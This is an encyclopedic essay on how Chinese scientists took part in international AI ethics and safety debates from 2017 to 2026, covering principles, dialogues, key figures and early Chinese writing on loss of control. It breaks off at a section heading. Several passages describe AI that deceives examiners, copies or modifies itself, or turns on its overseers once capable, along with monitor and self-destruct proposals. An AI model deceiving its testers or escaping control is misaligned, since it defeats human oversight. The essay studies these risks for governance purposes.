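# Chinese scientists and international AI safety, 2017 to 2026

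## Who takes part, and what do the main terms mean?

Chinese scientists have taken part in the international discussion of risks from artificial intelligence (AI) since about 2017, the year the Chinese government published its national AI plan. They have helped write ethics principles, signed warnings with foreign colleagues, advised the United Nations and met privately with American and European experts. Most work at universities or state-backed research institutes, and a few senior people do much of the public work. Their main subject has shifted from the fair and proper use of AI to the danger that the most capable systems could do harm on a very large scale.

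### AI ethics and frontier AI safety

AI ethics is the debate on fairness, privacy, accountability and human benefit in the use of AI, and it dominated international forums until 2022. Frontier AI safety is the effort to prevent grave harm from frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical standard for chatbots and similar services, contains an example of each. TC260 is the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards. It requires companies to check their models for discrimination by ethnicity, gender, age, health and other grounds, with at least 50 test questions for each kind. Discrimination is an ethics problem here because it harms particular people, it happens with products already on sale, and a company can find much of it by asking the questions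 and reading the answers.

Elsewhere in the standard, the committee tells companies to be cautious about AI that may be able to deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself. These are frontier safety problems, and a list of questions is a much weaker test for them, because a model that can deceive people might give its examiners the answers they hope for.

Which models count as frontier AI depends on the date. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), a survey by a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety, gave GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 as examples of frontier models and placed the older GPT-3 below the frontier. Newer models have long since surpassed all three. Concordia AI also counts narrow systems as frontier AI if they work in a dangerous enough field, such as bioengineering.

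Catastrophic risk is the possibility of harm to very large numbers of people. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) gives as examples AI-enabled attacks on critical infrastructure, help with the development of dangerous pathogens, and AI systems that escape human control. In the first two cases a person uses AI to do harm, so a developer can try to block the request or restrict access. The last case is loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Restricting access does little to prevent this, because the danger comes from the system's own behaviour and could arise even while its developers are using it as intended.

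### One word for "safety" and "security"

Chinese uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both "safety" and "security", which complicates translating the title of the TC260 standard. The committee's own English version reads "basic security requirements". The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University changed "security" to "safety" in its published translation because it judged that the text mainly concerns accidents and unforeseen problems, and is less concerned with deliberate abuse or sabotage. CSET later translated the finished national standard as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, but the introduction described the purpose as "safety and security".

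The English words "safety" and "security" are less settled than this suggests. CSET's translators, at Georgetown, put deliberate abuse under security. Concordia AI, in Beijing, puts misuse under safety and uses "security" for protecting AI systems against attack and compromise. A terrorist's use of a chatbot to design a chemical weapon would therefore be a security problem for CSET's translators but a safety problem for Concordia AI. Concordia AI writes "AI safety/security" where a Chinese text is ambiguous. This preserves the ambiguity but leaves readers to work out which meaning applies.

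*Anquan* also has a political sense, which matters more than the other two for understanding official documents. China's doctrine of national *anquan* covers politics, the economy and culture, and its chief aim, according to *Decoding China's Security*, is to protect the Communist Party's rule. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, has long approached AI safety in this political sense. Sheehan, in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, describes its main concern for most of the past five years as "content security", which means keeping AI from upsetting existing controls on what people can read and post.

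The TC260 standard lists 31 risks, beginning with eight kinds of content that violate "core socialist values", the first of which is incitement to subvert state power. Companies must keep at least 200 filter keywords for each of these eight kinds, and at least 100 for each kind of discrimination. Loss of human control is not among the 31 risks. The warning about AI that deceives or copies itself is in the general provisions, outside the chapters that companies must assess one by one, and the committee attached no test or pass mark to it. The text of the standard therefore includes all three meanings, but gives them very unequal force.

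Analysts disagree about how much weight foreigners should give to such texts. Some Western analysts see Chinese and international views of AI safety drawing together, and cite a pledge that major Chinese AI companies signed in December 2024. Alex Colville, in China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), objects that 10 of the 17 signatories also contributed to official standards that put political security first, so "safety" probably means the same in the pledge as in the standards. His argument is good for the pledge but weaker as a general rule, because the regulator's own use of the word has widened. Sheehan reports that over roughly the past two years the regulator and the bodies under it have taken up AI-enabled cyberattacks, psychological harm and loss of human control. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks that tools built for security,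 such as China's registry of algorithms, could later be used to regulate far more advanced systems, as he says in Sixth Tone's *AI Is Taking Off in China. So Are Worries About Its Future* (2024).

Individual speakers use the word broadly too. Fu (2025), in *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference*, divides Chinese concern about AI safety into two levels, one covering risks in present applications such as finance and health care, and the other covering future risks and international cooperation. The harms a text names, and what it obliges anyone to do about them, are therefore a better guide to its meaning than its title.

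### Official and unofficial talks

Diplomats classify international talks by who takes part. Track 1 talks are between governments, Track 1.5 talks mix officials with private experts, and Track 2 talks have no official representatives. *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue* (Xu and Sun, 2024) uses these definitions and gives the Geneva meeting of 14 May 2024, the first intergovernmental dialogue on AI between the United States and China, as an example of Track 1.

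A Track 1.5 meeting took place in Beijing on 25 August 2026. According to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026), Chinese agencies, local authorities and think tanks met American participants, including the Asia Society, and AI was one of several subjects. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) describes a typical Track 2 gathering, held off the record over four days in Beijing in October 2025, with former officials and people from universities, think tanks and industry.

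Participants in Track 2 dialogues cannot commit their governments to anything. R. David Edelman argues in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that this lack of authority is useful. He has taken part for seven years in a Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security between the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing. Private experts, he writes, have time that officials lack to look for places where the two countries' policies might overlap, while governments keep "total deniability" and can adopt whichever ideas they like. He claims that Track 2 may supply better ideas than official talks, but not that it offers better access. The drawback is that a government can ignore the results without explaining why.

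Scientists were long a minority in Track 2 talks on AI. Xu and Sun noted in 2024 that most participants in recent talks came from foreign policy and the military, with few from technical fields or industry, and that talks among such a group can easily narrow to geopolitics. Computer scientists have a larger part in the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and foreign scientists that began in October 2023.

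### Neither officials nor outsiders

Everyone in a Track 2 meeting speaks in a personal capacity, but Chinese professors usually have closer ties to their government than their American counterparts do. In *International AI safety dialogues*, Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) expected this to affect both what Chinese participants can say and how foreigners interpret it. They point to the Chinese government's stronger influence over universities and companies, and to bodies such as the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a research institute that builds large AI models with money from the central and city governments. They also note that at the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons, the Soviet participants had closer ties to their government than the Americans did.

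Singer and colleagues describe academics as a main channel through which policy ideas reach the Party leadership, since professors often advise senior leaders and can bring them technical knowledge and foreign arguments. University presidents are generally Party officials, which keeps research priorities in line with national aims. Sheehan cautions that in the Chinese system the people best placed to talk to Americans often have little real power, while powerful people often lack the experience or inclination to talk to foreigners.

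Xiao Qian, for example, holds senior posts at two Tsinghua institutes, one for security and strategy and one for the international governance of AI. She appeared with Edelman at the United Nations conference in Geneva where he gave his account of the Brookings talks. Her article *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* (roughly, "China and the US should jointly advance AI safety"; Xiao, 2026), written for the American magazine *Foreign Policy* and republished in Chinese by Tsinghua, advised both governments on their coming official dialogue. She holds no government office in these roles, but it would be odd to treat her as just a private citizen. A public statement from someone in her position is weak evidence of what Beijing will do, though somewhat better evidence of what it is content for people to say abroad.

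The Americans are not pure outsiders either. Edelman and his Brookings colleague Ryan Hass have both worked in the US government.

### Six people

Six names recur throughout. The posts below are those that IDAIS and Singer and colleagues list, for the most part as of 2025.

Andrew Yao is a computer scientist and dean of the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute. He is also dean of Tsinghua's Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences and its College of AI. He is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and has warned of severe AI risks at conferences in China and abroad.

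Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the internet company Baidu, is a chair professor at Tsinghua and dean of its Institute for AI Industry Research. He and Yao were among the four conveners of the first IDAIS meeting.

Zeng Yi is a professor at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, where he works on brain-inspired AI, ethics and safety. He also directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and served on the United Nations' High-level Advisory Body on AI.

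Zhang Hongjiang was the founding chairman of BAAI. He is a foreign member of the US National Academy of Engineering.

Xue Lan is dean of Schwarzman College, which runs an international master's programme at Tsinghua University, and director of the university's Institute for AI International Governance. He is also an outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet.

Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, leads Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy. In February 2025 she publicly presented the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of institutions that acts as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes. AI safety institutes are government-backed bodies that study or test advanced AI for serious risks.

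The word "scientists" fits the group only loosely, since Fu is a former diplomat and Xue a policy scholar. Four of the six work at Tsinghua, so a statement signed by several of them is better evidence of views at Tsinghua and among its associates than of views among Chinese researchers at large. Less well-known researchers elsewhere do most of the laboratory work on frontier safety. Concordia AI counted 11 key research groups in 2024, mostly at universities in Beijing and Shanghai, with a few in companies and state-backed laboratories.

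### Three periods

The years since the national plan fall into three rough periods. From 2017 to 2022, the main common subject was AI ethics. In 2023 and 2024, it was frontier AI and catastrophic risk. In 2025 and 2026, more depended on China's own safety institutions and on whether the US and Chinese governments would talk directly. Singer and colleagues trace concern about catastrophic risk among a small group of Chinese scientists back to the late 2010s, during the first period.

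## What did Chinese scientists do in international AI ethics after the 2017 national plan?

Chinese scientists mostly wrote principles. Between 2019 and 2021 they drafted the Beijing AI Principles, sat on the science ministry committee that produced national principles and then more detailed norms, and helped write a UN recommendation on AI ethics. With colleagues at Cambridge, they also studied why Chinese and Western experts trusted each other so little. Zeng Yi took part in all of this work.

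### What the State Council asked for

China's State Council released the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017. It is mainly an industrial strategy. Its opening lines set the aim of building "China's first-mover advantage" (DigiChina, *Full Translation*, 2017), and its targets for the size of the core AI industry are more than 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030.

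The plan's goals for AI rules have the same three deadlines. The State Council wanted the first ethical norms, policies and regulations in place in some areas by 2020. By 2025 it wanted an initial system of AI laws, ethical norms and policies, and the ability to assess and control AI security (the Chinese word is again *anquan*). It wanted a more complete system by 2030.

The 2017 plan covers ethics mostly in a chapter on "guarantee measures". The State Council wanted research on civil and criminal responsibility in cases involving AI, a way to trace faults to the responsible party, and quick work on safety rules for self-driving cars and service robots, which were already closer to everyday use. It also wanted a code of conduct for people who design AI products. It called for systematic testing methods for safety assessment, an early-warning mechanism, and supervision of algorithms from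 design to use. It was concerned about employment in the near term and social ethics in the long term.

The State Council promised that China would "actively participate in global governance of AI" and study common problems such as "robot alienation and safety supervision". The passage does not define "robot alienation", which presumably refers to robots that stop serving people and start acting against them. If so, the phrase is the passage's closest reference to loss of control.

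The extent of China's international ambitions is debatable. According to a study in the philosophy repository PhilArchive, one of the plan's aims was for China to become "the driving force in defining ethical norms and standards for AI". The plan's wording on ethics is weaker, as the State Council promised only to participate and cooperate. It went further on technical standards, encouraging Chinese companies to "participate in or lead" international work.

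The plan mattered to academics because it set deadlines for norms that China did not yet have, and the first steps towards them were research. The State Council also ordered the creation of a strategy advisory committee and asked think tanks to study major questions about AI. A professor who wanted to hold a meeting on AI ethics with foreign colleagues could now cite a cabinet document calling for such work.

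In 2018, Xi Jinping called for the "healthy development" of AI through laws, ethics and institutions, according to *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives* by MERICS, a Berlin think tank on China. MERICS gives unemployment and changes to social ethics as the leadership's examples of long-term challenges, which are quite different concerns from superintelligence.

### Fifteen principles from Beijing

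BAAI released the Beijing AI Principles in May 2019, probably on the 25th. Zeng was the lead drafter. The International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, which Zeng directs, gives that date on its page *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*. A journal reprint, *Beijing AI Principles* (2019), gives the 28th, but Xinhua had already reported the release on the 26th in *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019).

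Zeng told Xinhua, the state news agency, that the principles showed a "willingness to create a dialogue with the international society". But the endorsers his centre names are all Chinese: Tsinghua, Peking University, two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and an industry alliance. BAAI itself depends on government money, so the principles came from a group of institutions close to the state, and they had no legal force.

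The fifteen Beijing AI Principles fall into three groups. Seven cover research and development. Under these, developers should respect privacy, dignity, freedom, autonomy and rights, make their systems as fair and transparent as possible, and share the benefits through open platforms so that no company monopolises data. Three cover use, including informed consent and a way to withdraw data or services when something unexpected happens. The other five cover governance, and include caution about applications that could have a huge effect on employment and a warning that governance should match the state of the technology so that it doesn't hinder proper use.

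In the governance principle "Long-term Planning", the drafters encouraged continuous research on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the broad abilities of a human being, and of superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond them. In another, "Harmony and Cooperation", they called for cooperation across disciplines, organisations and regions "so as to avoid malicious AI race". They did not define a malicious race or say who would stop one.

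A largely Western group of researchers agreed on the Asilomar AI Principles at a conference in California in January 2017, half a year before the Chinese plan. They wrote that planning and mitigation for "catastrophic or existential risks" must be in proportion to the risks' expected impact. The Beijing drafters mentioned neither catastrophe nor extinction, and encouraged research where the Asilomar group had said "must". The Beijing clause on racing is broader than the Asilomar principle on an arms race, which covers only lethal autonomous weapons, because it could also apply to companies and civilian AI.

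The bilingual copy also shows how easily such texts change in translation. In English, one Asilomar principle warns against strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI. The Chinese version gives almost the opposite advice. It means roughly that people should avoid assuming too high an upper limit, and that there is no consensus about this.

The Beijing drafters had also promised more specific guidelines for particular fields. One result was *Artificial Intelligence for Children*, a set of principles from the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance. The principles include training to keep children and parents from "blind faith" in AI.

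### The ministry's committee

On 17 June 2019, about three weeks after the Beijing release, a committee of the science ministry published eight principles for the whole country. Its chairman, Xue Lan, said the ministry had set up the committee in March to recommend policy and find areas for international cooperation. New America's *Translation* (2019) names seven members: Xue, Zeng and three other academics, plus Zhou Bowen of the online retailer JD.com and Yin Qi of the facial-recognition company Megvii.

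Much of the committee's text matches the Beijing text, including its support for fairness, privacy and transparency and its opposition to data monopolies, unsurprisingly since Zeng was involved in both. The long-term clause is vaguer, however. It leaves out AGI and superintelligence and mentions only "potential future risks from increasingly advanced AI". The committee also left out the AI race, and instead called for international dialogue "with full respect for each country's principles and practices" and a broad consensus on an international framework.

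A government committee has to write something many departments can accept, which may be enough to explain the milder language. The phrase about respect also leaves any country free to reject a norm it dislikes. Scientists could discuss superintelligence more easily under BAAI's name than under the ministry's.

The same committee published its Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence on 25 September 2021, with six basic requirements and 18 more specific ones for managing, developing, supplying and using AI. One of the six is that AI must stay under human control, which the English translations word differently. In CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), people have the right to "terminate AI system operations at any time", and AI is "always under human control". AGORA's *Ethical Norms for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence*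 (2021), from a database of AI policy documents, uses the translation by Zeng's centre. It gives people only the right to "suspend" a system, which could be temporary, but says the control must be "meaningful". That word comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, where campaigners use it to mean that a person must understand what a system is doing and be able to intervene.

In 2021 the sentence probably referred mainly to control by customers and operators, although today it reads like a rule against loss of control. The committee put it straight after the rights to refuse an AI service and to stop dealing with one. The committee says it considered ethical concerns about privacy, bias, discrimination and fairness. Another of the six basic requirements is not to "underestimate or exaggerate ethical risks".

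Still, the wording has lasted. Xi used the phrase "always under human control" in Shanghai in July 2026, in a passage about preventing loss of control, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an American group that campaigns on the dangers of superintelligence, and it chose its quotations to show that China is willing to cooperate. Xi did repeat the phrase, but that does not prove his speechwriters took it from the committee's text.

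The norms are weak on enforcement. CSET's introduction notes that the committee did not specify how the norms would be enforced or mention punishments. Other bodies "may" write more detailed rules based on the norms.

### UNESCO's recommendation

Chinese experts helped draft UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI. UNESCO's director-general appointed 24 experts to write it in March 2020, and Zeng was one of them, according to the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *Supporting the Implementation of UNESCO Recommendation on AI Ethics* (2022). The experts met online because of the pandemic and finished a first version by early May, according to UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). A three-month public consultation followed.

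Governments then took over the draft, and around 300 people from 102 member states and 49 observers attended the intergovernmental meeting on it. UNESCO's *Final Report of the Rapporteur* (2021) lists the United States among the observers because it was not a member at the time. Zeng, who had first worked on the text as an individual expert, took part in the intergovernmental consultations as a representative of China. This is a clear example of the double role that Chinese academics often have, and it would be hard to separate his own views from his country's in the resulting text.

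According to UNESCO, all 193 of its member states adopted the recommendation on AI ethics by acclamation in November 2021. Computer Weekly's *Unesco member states adopt AI ethics recommendation* lists its main subjects as transparency, accountability, data protection, surveillance, social scoring and the environment. China joined the agreement even though Western critics had attacked it for years over surveillance and social scoring. Such agreement is easier to reach because a recommendation, unlike a treaty, does not bind states.

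UNESCO is part of the UN system, which Singer and colleagues describe as China's traditionally preferred venue for international engagement on AI. Zeng also joined the World Health Organization's expert group on AI in health care while keeping his seat on the national committee, according to the Singapore Conference on AI's *Yi Zeng* (2025).

### Asking why cooperation was so hard

Three Cambridge researchers wrote *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues, 2020) with Zeng and with Zhe Liu of Peking University. The paper drew on a July 2019 workshop with participants from British, Chinese and Japanese universities and institutes. Most participants already worked on cross-border projects, and the paper acknowledges that the group could not represent the full range of views in its regions.

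The paper puts mistrust first among the barriers, above all mistrust between the United States and China. Some participants knew of meetings on the geopolitics of Chinese AI that had excluded Chinese people, and of events where "what should be done about China" was a main question. The paper traces the mistrust to political rivalry and to a belief that Eastern and Western values cannot be reconciled. It also cites uses of AI such as the tracking of China's Uighur minority and American systems for immigration control and predicting crime. Distance, language and immigration rules were practical obstacles, and American visa policy was getting stricter for Chinese researchers at the time.

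ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues claim that people underestimate how much of the damage comes from misunderstanding rather than real disagreement. One of their examples is the translation of the 2017 plan. DigiChina's translators wrote that China would become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. Fu Ying and participants at the workshop preferred "a primary AI innovation center of the world". Chinese has no articles, so the original allows both readings. Eric Schmidt, the former chairman of Google's parent company, took the plan to mean that "By 2030 they will dominate the industries of AI."

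The correction is fair. Schmidt overstated one sentence of the plan, but he was not far wrong about its ambition. In the same list of goals for 2030, the State Council wrote of "occupying the commanding heights of AI technology".

Privacy is a harder example. To counter the idea that China cares little about it, the paper notes that the Ministry of Public Security banned 100 apps in November 2019 for failing to meet data privacy standards. The ban is good evidence that the government restrains companies, but Western worries are at least as much about what the government itself does with data, which the ban does not address. The paper accepts that "deep and fundamental disagreements" will remain over the relationship between the individual, society and the state.

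The paper's next argument, that people can agree on a rule for different reasons, is less vulnerable to this objection. Philosophers call this an "overlapping consensus", and the standard example is human rights, which people can defend from Western philosophy or from Buddhism. The philosopher Wong had objected that norms with so many possible justifications may become too thin to mean anything. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues reply that a norm is stronger if several traditions support it, provided that each really does. That condition is hard to meet for AI principles. "Respect privacy" was in nearly every text of the period, but cultures may rank it quite differently when it conflicts with security, as the paper says.

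The proposals are modest and aimed at universities:

- joint research, for example on which questions need global rules and which can vary by region;
- good translations of the main papers and policy documents in both directions, since Chinese researchers usually read English while few Western ones read Chinese;
- moving the leading conferences between continents, which would spread the cost of travel and the trouble with visas;
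- joint or exchange programmes for doctoral students and postdocs, since the writers knew of only one fellowship specifically on AI ethics and governance.

The discussion of joint research also includes a remark that people everywhere value safety and security, so it might be easier to start by agreeing to avoid threats to them than by agreeing on values. This anticipates much of what scientists on both sides tried after 2023.

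The paper uses precedents to argue that such efforts could influence powerful states. Networks of experts helped the Americans and Russians reach a shared understanding of nuclear arms control, and others helped coordinate policy on the ozone layer. But the paper leaves the study of power and political tension to future research, a large omission when the United States and China were already in a trade dispute. Gabbott wrote in *The Bumpy Road Toward Global AI Governance* that the paper had received little attention outside specialist academic circles.

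Zeng's centre and Cambridge continued to collaborate, running a series of workshops from 2019 to 2022. The last had speakers from Britain, the United States, Russia, Brazil, Malaysia, New Zealand and South Africa, according to the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *The 3rd Cross-cultural AI Ethics and Governance workshop* (2023). China also had a yearly forum, and the Berggruen Institute's *Ethics in Digital Governance* describes its third meeting, which the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence held with the Berggruen centre at Peking University during the pandemic. A main topic was the risk that digital measures against COVID-19 would collect too much personal information.

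### Why the work took the form of ethics

The State Council had asked for ethical norms by 2020, and the principles of May and June 2019 came a year early. Because China's leaders had explicitly requested work on ethics, scientists ran little political risk in doing it with foreigners.

The Beijing AI Principles were a numbered list of aims, a common format internationally at the time. In 2018 sixteen countries released national AI strategies, all with at least some ethical principles, according to *Global AI Ethics* (2019). According to the timeline in TechNode's *Beijing AI principles a step in the right direction* (2019), Baidu's chief executive discussed his company's principles in May 2018, Google published its own in June and IBM followed in September. In October Baidu joined the Partnership on AI, an industry body founded by American companies. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation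 and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries and do not include China, released its principles on 22 May 2019, three days before the Beijing launch. A Chinese institute that wanted to be heard abroad had good reason to publish a list, and could do so easily because such lists commit nobody to very much.

The AI systems of the time shaped the ethics discussions more than the national plan or governments' fondness for principles did. In 2017 the State Council cited China's strength in speech and image recognition and looked forward to self-driving cars and service robots. Such systems can invade privacy, discriminate, put people out of work or cause accidents, and the principles are about those harms. Superintelligence was still theoretical. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues warned that it might bring catastrophic risks, but only in a closing section on future research, and they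 noted that most experts thought such advances were decades away. In 2023 the plan was still in force and governments still favored principles, but the technology had changed most, and the subject of the talks changed with it.

Even so, the two periods overlapped. A few Chinese researchers were already publishing technical papers on the risks of AGI. In 2019 Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, joined a discussion of AI safety in Beijing with Schmidt and asked for the Chinese view. Fu later recalled answering that people should be able to keep AI under control if China and the United States worked together with everyone else. If countries used advanced AI against each other, she said, "the machines are more likely to gain the upper hand".

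## Did Chinese researchers discuss loss of control over AI before 2023?

Yes, though few took part and they wrote mainly for each other. By the time OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, two Chinese computer scientists had argued in print about whether anyone should try to build human-level AI, a team at Peking University had published proposals for keeping it under control, and most respondents to a Chinese survey had said that it would threaten human existence. Chinese concern about extreme AI risk therefore began before ChatGPT, contrary to a common account.

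### How the idea arrived

Popular writing brought the idea to a wide public first. In January 2015 Tim Urban, an American blogger, posted a long essay on the road to superintelligence. A Chinese translation followed in February and spread widely on WeChat, China's main messaging app. Wang Weilian (2015), an AI researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, responded with *奇点理论* (roughly, "Singularity theory") in the magazine of the China Computer Federation. He complained of wild speculation and hand-drawn charts with no sources or real data. He wrote that many readers were asking whether AI had come so far that people could only wait to die. The column *人工智能的五大派* (2015) (roughly, "The five schools of AI"), in a Chinese science journal, described constant warnings that machines would rule humans. The columnist thought many of the disputes about AI arose because people meant different things by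 the term.

Foreign visitors also brought the idea to China. On 19 July 2017, the day before the State Council released its AI plan, the Shanghai newspaper Wenhui Bao (2017) printed an engineer's question about the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari, who had told a Beijing audience that organic humans would gradually come to an end. Yu Hai, a humanities scholar, replied that this could be true only if the machines were conscious, which Harari himself said present machines were not. Yu also trusted future people not to let their own creation destroy them.

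Yu had made a different point in a debate that Wenhui Bao printed the day before. In May the Go program AlphaGo had beaten the Chinese champion Ke Jie 3–0, and many people worried about human dignity. Yu compared the defeat to the blows that Copernicus, Marx and Freud had dealt to human pride, and added that AI could still do rather little. The headline called for ethical "brakes", but the worry here was about humanity's status rather than loss of control.

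The Asilomar AI Principles also circulated in Chinese, though it is hard to say how many researchers read them. Books on superintelligence by two Western writers had a clearer influence, because the Peking University team took much of its argument from them.

Some Chinese ideas also reached Western readers. *The Bostrom of China*, an early issue of the newsletter Ding wrote as a graduate student at Oxford, presented an essay by Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. The title compares Zhao to Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* did much to start the Western debate. Zhao treated superintelligence as an existential risk and set out conditions for surviving it. Humans would need almost limitless energy, so that they and the machines had no reason to fight over it. Engineers would have to build a kind of bomb into AI systems that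 would destroy any system that tried to change its own program. Zhao also wanted a new world politics based on *tianxia* ("all under heaven"), an old Chinese idea of a single order that includes everyone.

The self-destruct device in Zhao's essay is a direct answer to loss of control, but a system clever enough to rewrite itself might also be able to disarm the device, an obvious difficulty that the essay leaves unresolved. Ding had not heard of Zhao until a friend sent him the essay, although a professor of political philosophy told him that Zhao was very influential in China. Foreigners could easily miss this debate even when looking for it.

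A group of other philosophers spent 18 months discussing AI, including which human values, if any, it should contain or learn, according to *Context and Inquiry*, which introduces nine of their essays in English. Their book came out in Chinese in February 2020.

### Whether to build strong AI

In January 2018 Zhou Zhihua, a machine-learning researcher at Nanjing University, published a two-page essay on "strong AI" in the China Computer Federation's magazine. Chinese researchers often use this term for systems that match or surpass people in all areas, and "weak AI" for systems that do one kind of task. According to the Peking University paper, *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu, Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2021), Zhou held that recent progress had come from weak AI and that mainstream researchers were not aiming at strong AI. He also advised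 against pursuing strong AI because of the worries it raised.

Huang Tiejun of Peking University replied in the next issue. According to Liu and colleagues, who include Huang, he argued that humanity could not stop at weak AI, that nobody could hold back the evolution of intelligence, and that major scientific questions such as the nature of consciousness were still open.

The case for avoiding strong AI depends largely on whether one group's restraint makes any difference. Zhou believed that few serious researchers wanted strong AI, in which case leaving it alone would require little sacrifice and might work. Huang believed it was coming anyway, in which case a researcher who refused to work on it would give up the chance to make it safer. Zhou's premise no longer holds, since leading AI companies now openly aim to build AGI. Huang's position is also weak in one respect, because people who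 say a technology is unstoppable are often the ones building it, and Huang was promoting brain-like computers as a route to AGI.

Others focused more on how soon advanced AI would arrive than on its dangers. The same paper cites Zhang Bo, a veteran AI researcher, for the view that real AI was still far off, and the mathematician Xu Zongben for the view that autonomous intelligence would take decades. Someone who agreed with them could accept the risk in principle without considering it urgent.

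Two historians of science at the same institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences wrote with more urgency in the August 2020 issue of the same journal. Wang Yanyu (2020), in *人工智能风险研究* (roughly, "Research on AI risk"), treated strong AI as the major AI risk of the future. He argued that existing governance could not contain it, because ethical rules fail, companies do not police themselves, and no area of science is off limits. He asked scholars to create a field of AI risk research, which suggests that China did not yet have much of one. Liu Yidong (2020), in *科技重大风险与人类安全危机* (roughly, "Major technological risks and the crisis of human security"), considered dangerous technology more broadly. He saw serious gaps in every defence against it, and wanted countries to move from competition towards cooperation.

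Yuan Wei (2021) took the opposite view in *Is Artificial Intelligence to Rule or Serve Human Beings?*, arguing from Marxist theory that AI's benefits and risks both come from how people use it, and that this use depends on a society's mode of production. The argument accounts reasonably well for harms such as unemployment and surveillance, but it leaves little room for loss of control.

### The Peking University paper

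Liu and colleagues published the most detailed of these works in June 2021. The senior co-authors were Huang and Gao Wen, a computer scientist at the same university. Liu and colleagues define AGI as a single system that can handle every kind of intelligent behaviour and, unlike many Western writers on AI risk, treat consciousness as central to it.

They trace the danger to three sources:

- **Models that nobody can explain.** If a brain-like computer diagnoses a patient, doctors can estimate its reliability only from statistics, because they cannot see which facts led to the diagnosis. They also cannot tell whether something has interfered with it.
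- **Unreliable algorithms and hardware.** The examples are a European rocket launch that failed because a number was too long for the hardware, and the "flash crash" on Wall Street. Hackers belong here too.
- **Autonomous consciousness that escapes control.** People can control the first version of a system. But AGI could design the rules of its own development, improve itself again and again, and pass beyond human understanding.

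The first two also apply to ordinary software, so only the last is loss of control in the full sense. The team then proposes assessing the risk by a system's capability, motivation and behaviour.

They illustrate AI's capability with an image from *Life 3.0*, a book by the physicist Max Tegmark, who took it from the roboticist Hans Moravec. Human abilities form a landscape in which the hardest tasks for computers are the highest ground, and a rising sea marks what computers can already do. The critical point comes when computers can design AI themselves. They illustrate AI's motivation with Bostrom's "treacherous turn". A weak AI causes little worry because people can control it, but once it surpasses them, they cannot be sure it will keep obeying.

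The best point Liu and colleagues make in the paper is that an AGI's good behaviour in early tests is poor evidence of good behaviour later. They compare using an AGI to hiring an agent, except that this agent can work out its own strategies. Safety researchers still struggle with this problem. Liu and colleagues call their framework an assessment system, but it has no tests, scores or thresholds, and is closer to a list of questions an assessor should ask.

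The remedies come in two stages. During research, the team wants scientists to:

1. make models explainable, with help from neuroscience, mathematics and "meta-learning", in which a system learns how to learn;
2. limit an AGI's values by writing explicit rules for each action it may take, while a separate monitor watches its behaviour and interrupts it when it goes wrong;
3. standardise model designs, training methods, datasets and safety requirements.

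Some of this does not fit the team's diagnosis. The monitor relies on an AGI's behaviour, although the team has just explained why behaviour can mislead. Much of the case for standards is about faster computation and easier reuse of models, which are useful but do little for safety. More oddly, in discussing meta-learning, the team looks forward to an AGI that could "produce autonomous consciousness" as people do, although this is the third danger on its own list.

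Liu and colleagues propose guarding against human misuse and design errors once AGI is in use, and then trying to give the system good motives. They discuss four methods from Bostrom for the second step. The first is to state rules or goals directly, but rules can't cover every case and goals are easy to misstate. An AI told to keep people smiling might simply stimulate their facial muscles. The second is to train the system to limit its own ambitions. The third is to start from an agent with good motives and make it more intelligent, though its motives might not survive the change. The fourth is to give the AI a procedure for working out the right rules itself.

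The team hopes to go further and give the machine human values, perhaps by reinforcement learning (training by reward) or by letting many candidate rules compete. They admit that human values evolved over a very long time and would be hard to reproduce. They also ask for more specialists and international cooperation, with shared research results.

Their conclusion goes well beyond the Beijing AI Principles. They expect catastrophe by default if AI sets off an "intelligence explosion", a runaway process of self-improvement. They propose designing a controlled explosion with the right starting conditions, but they do not discuss whether people should avoid one altogether, or mention Zhou's 2018 advice.

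### What 1,032 people thought

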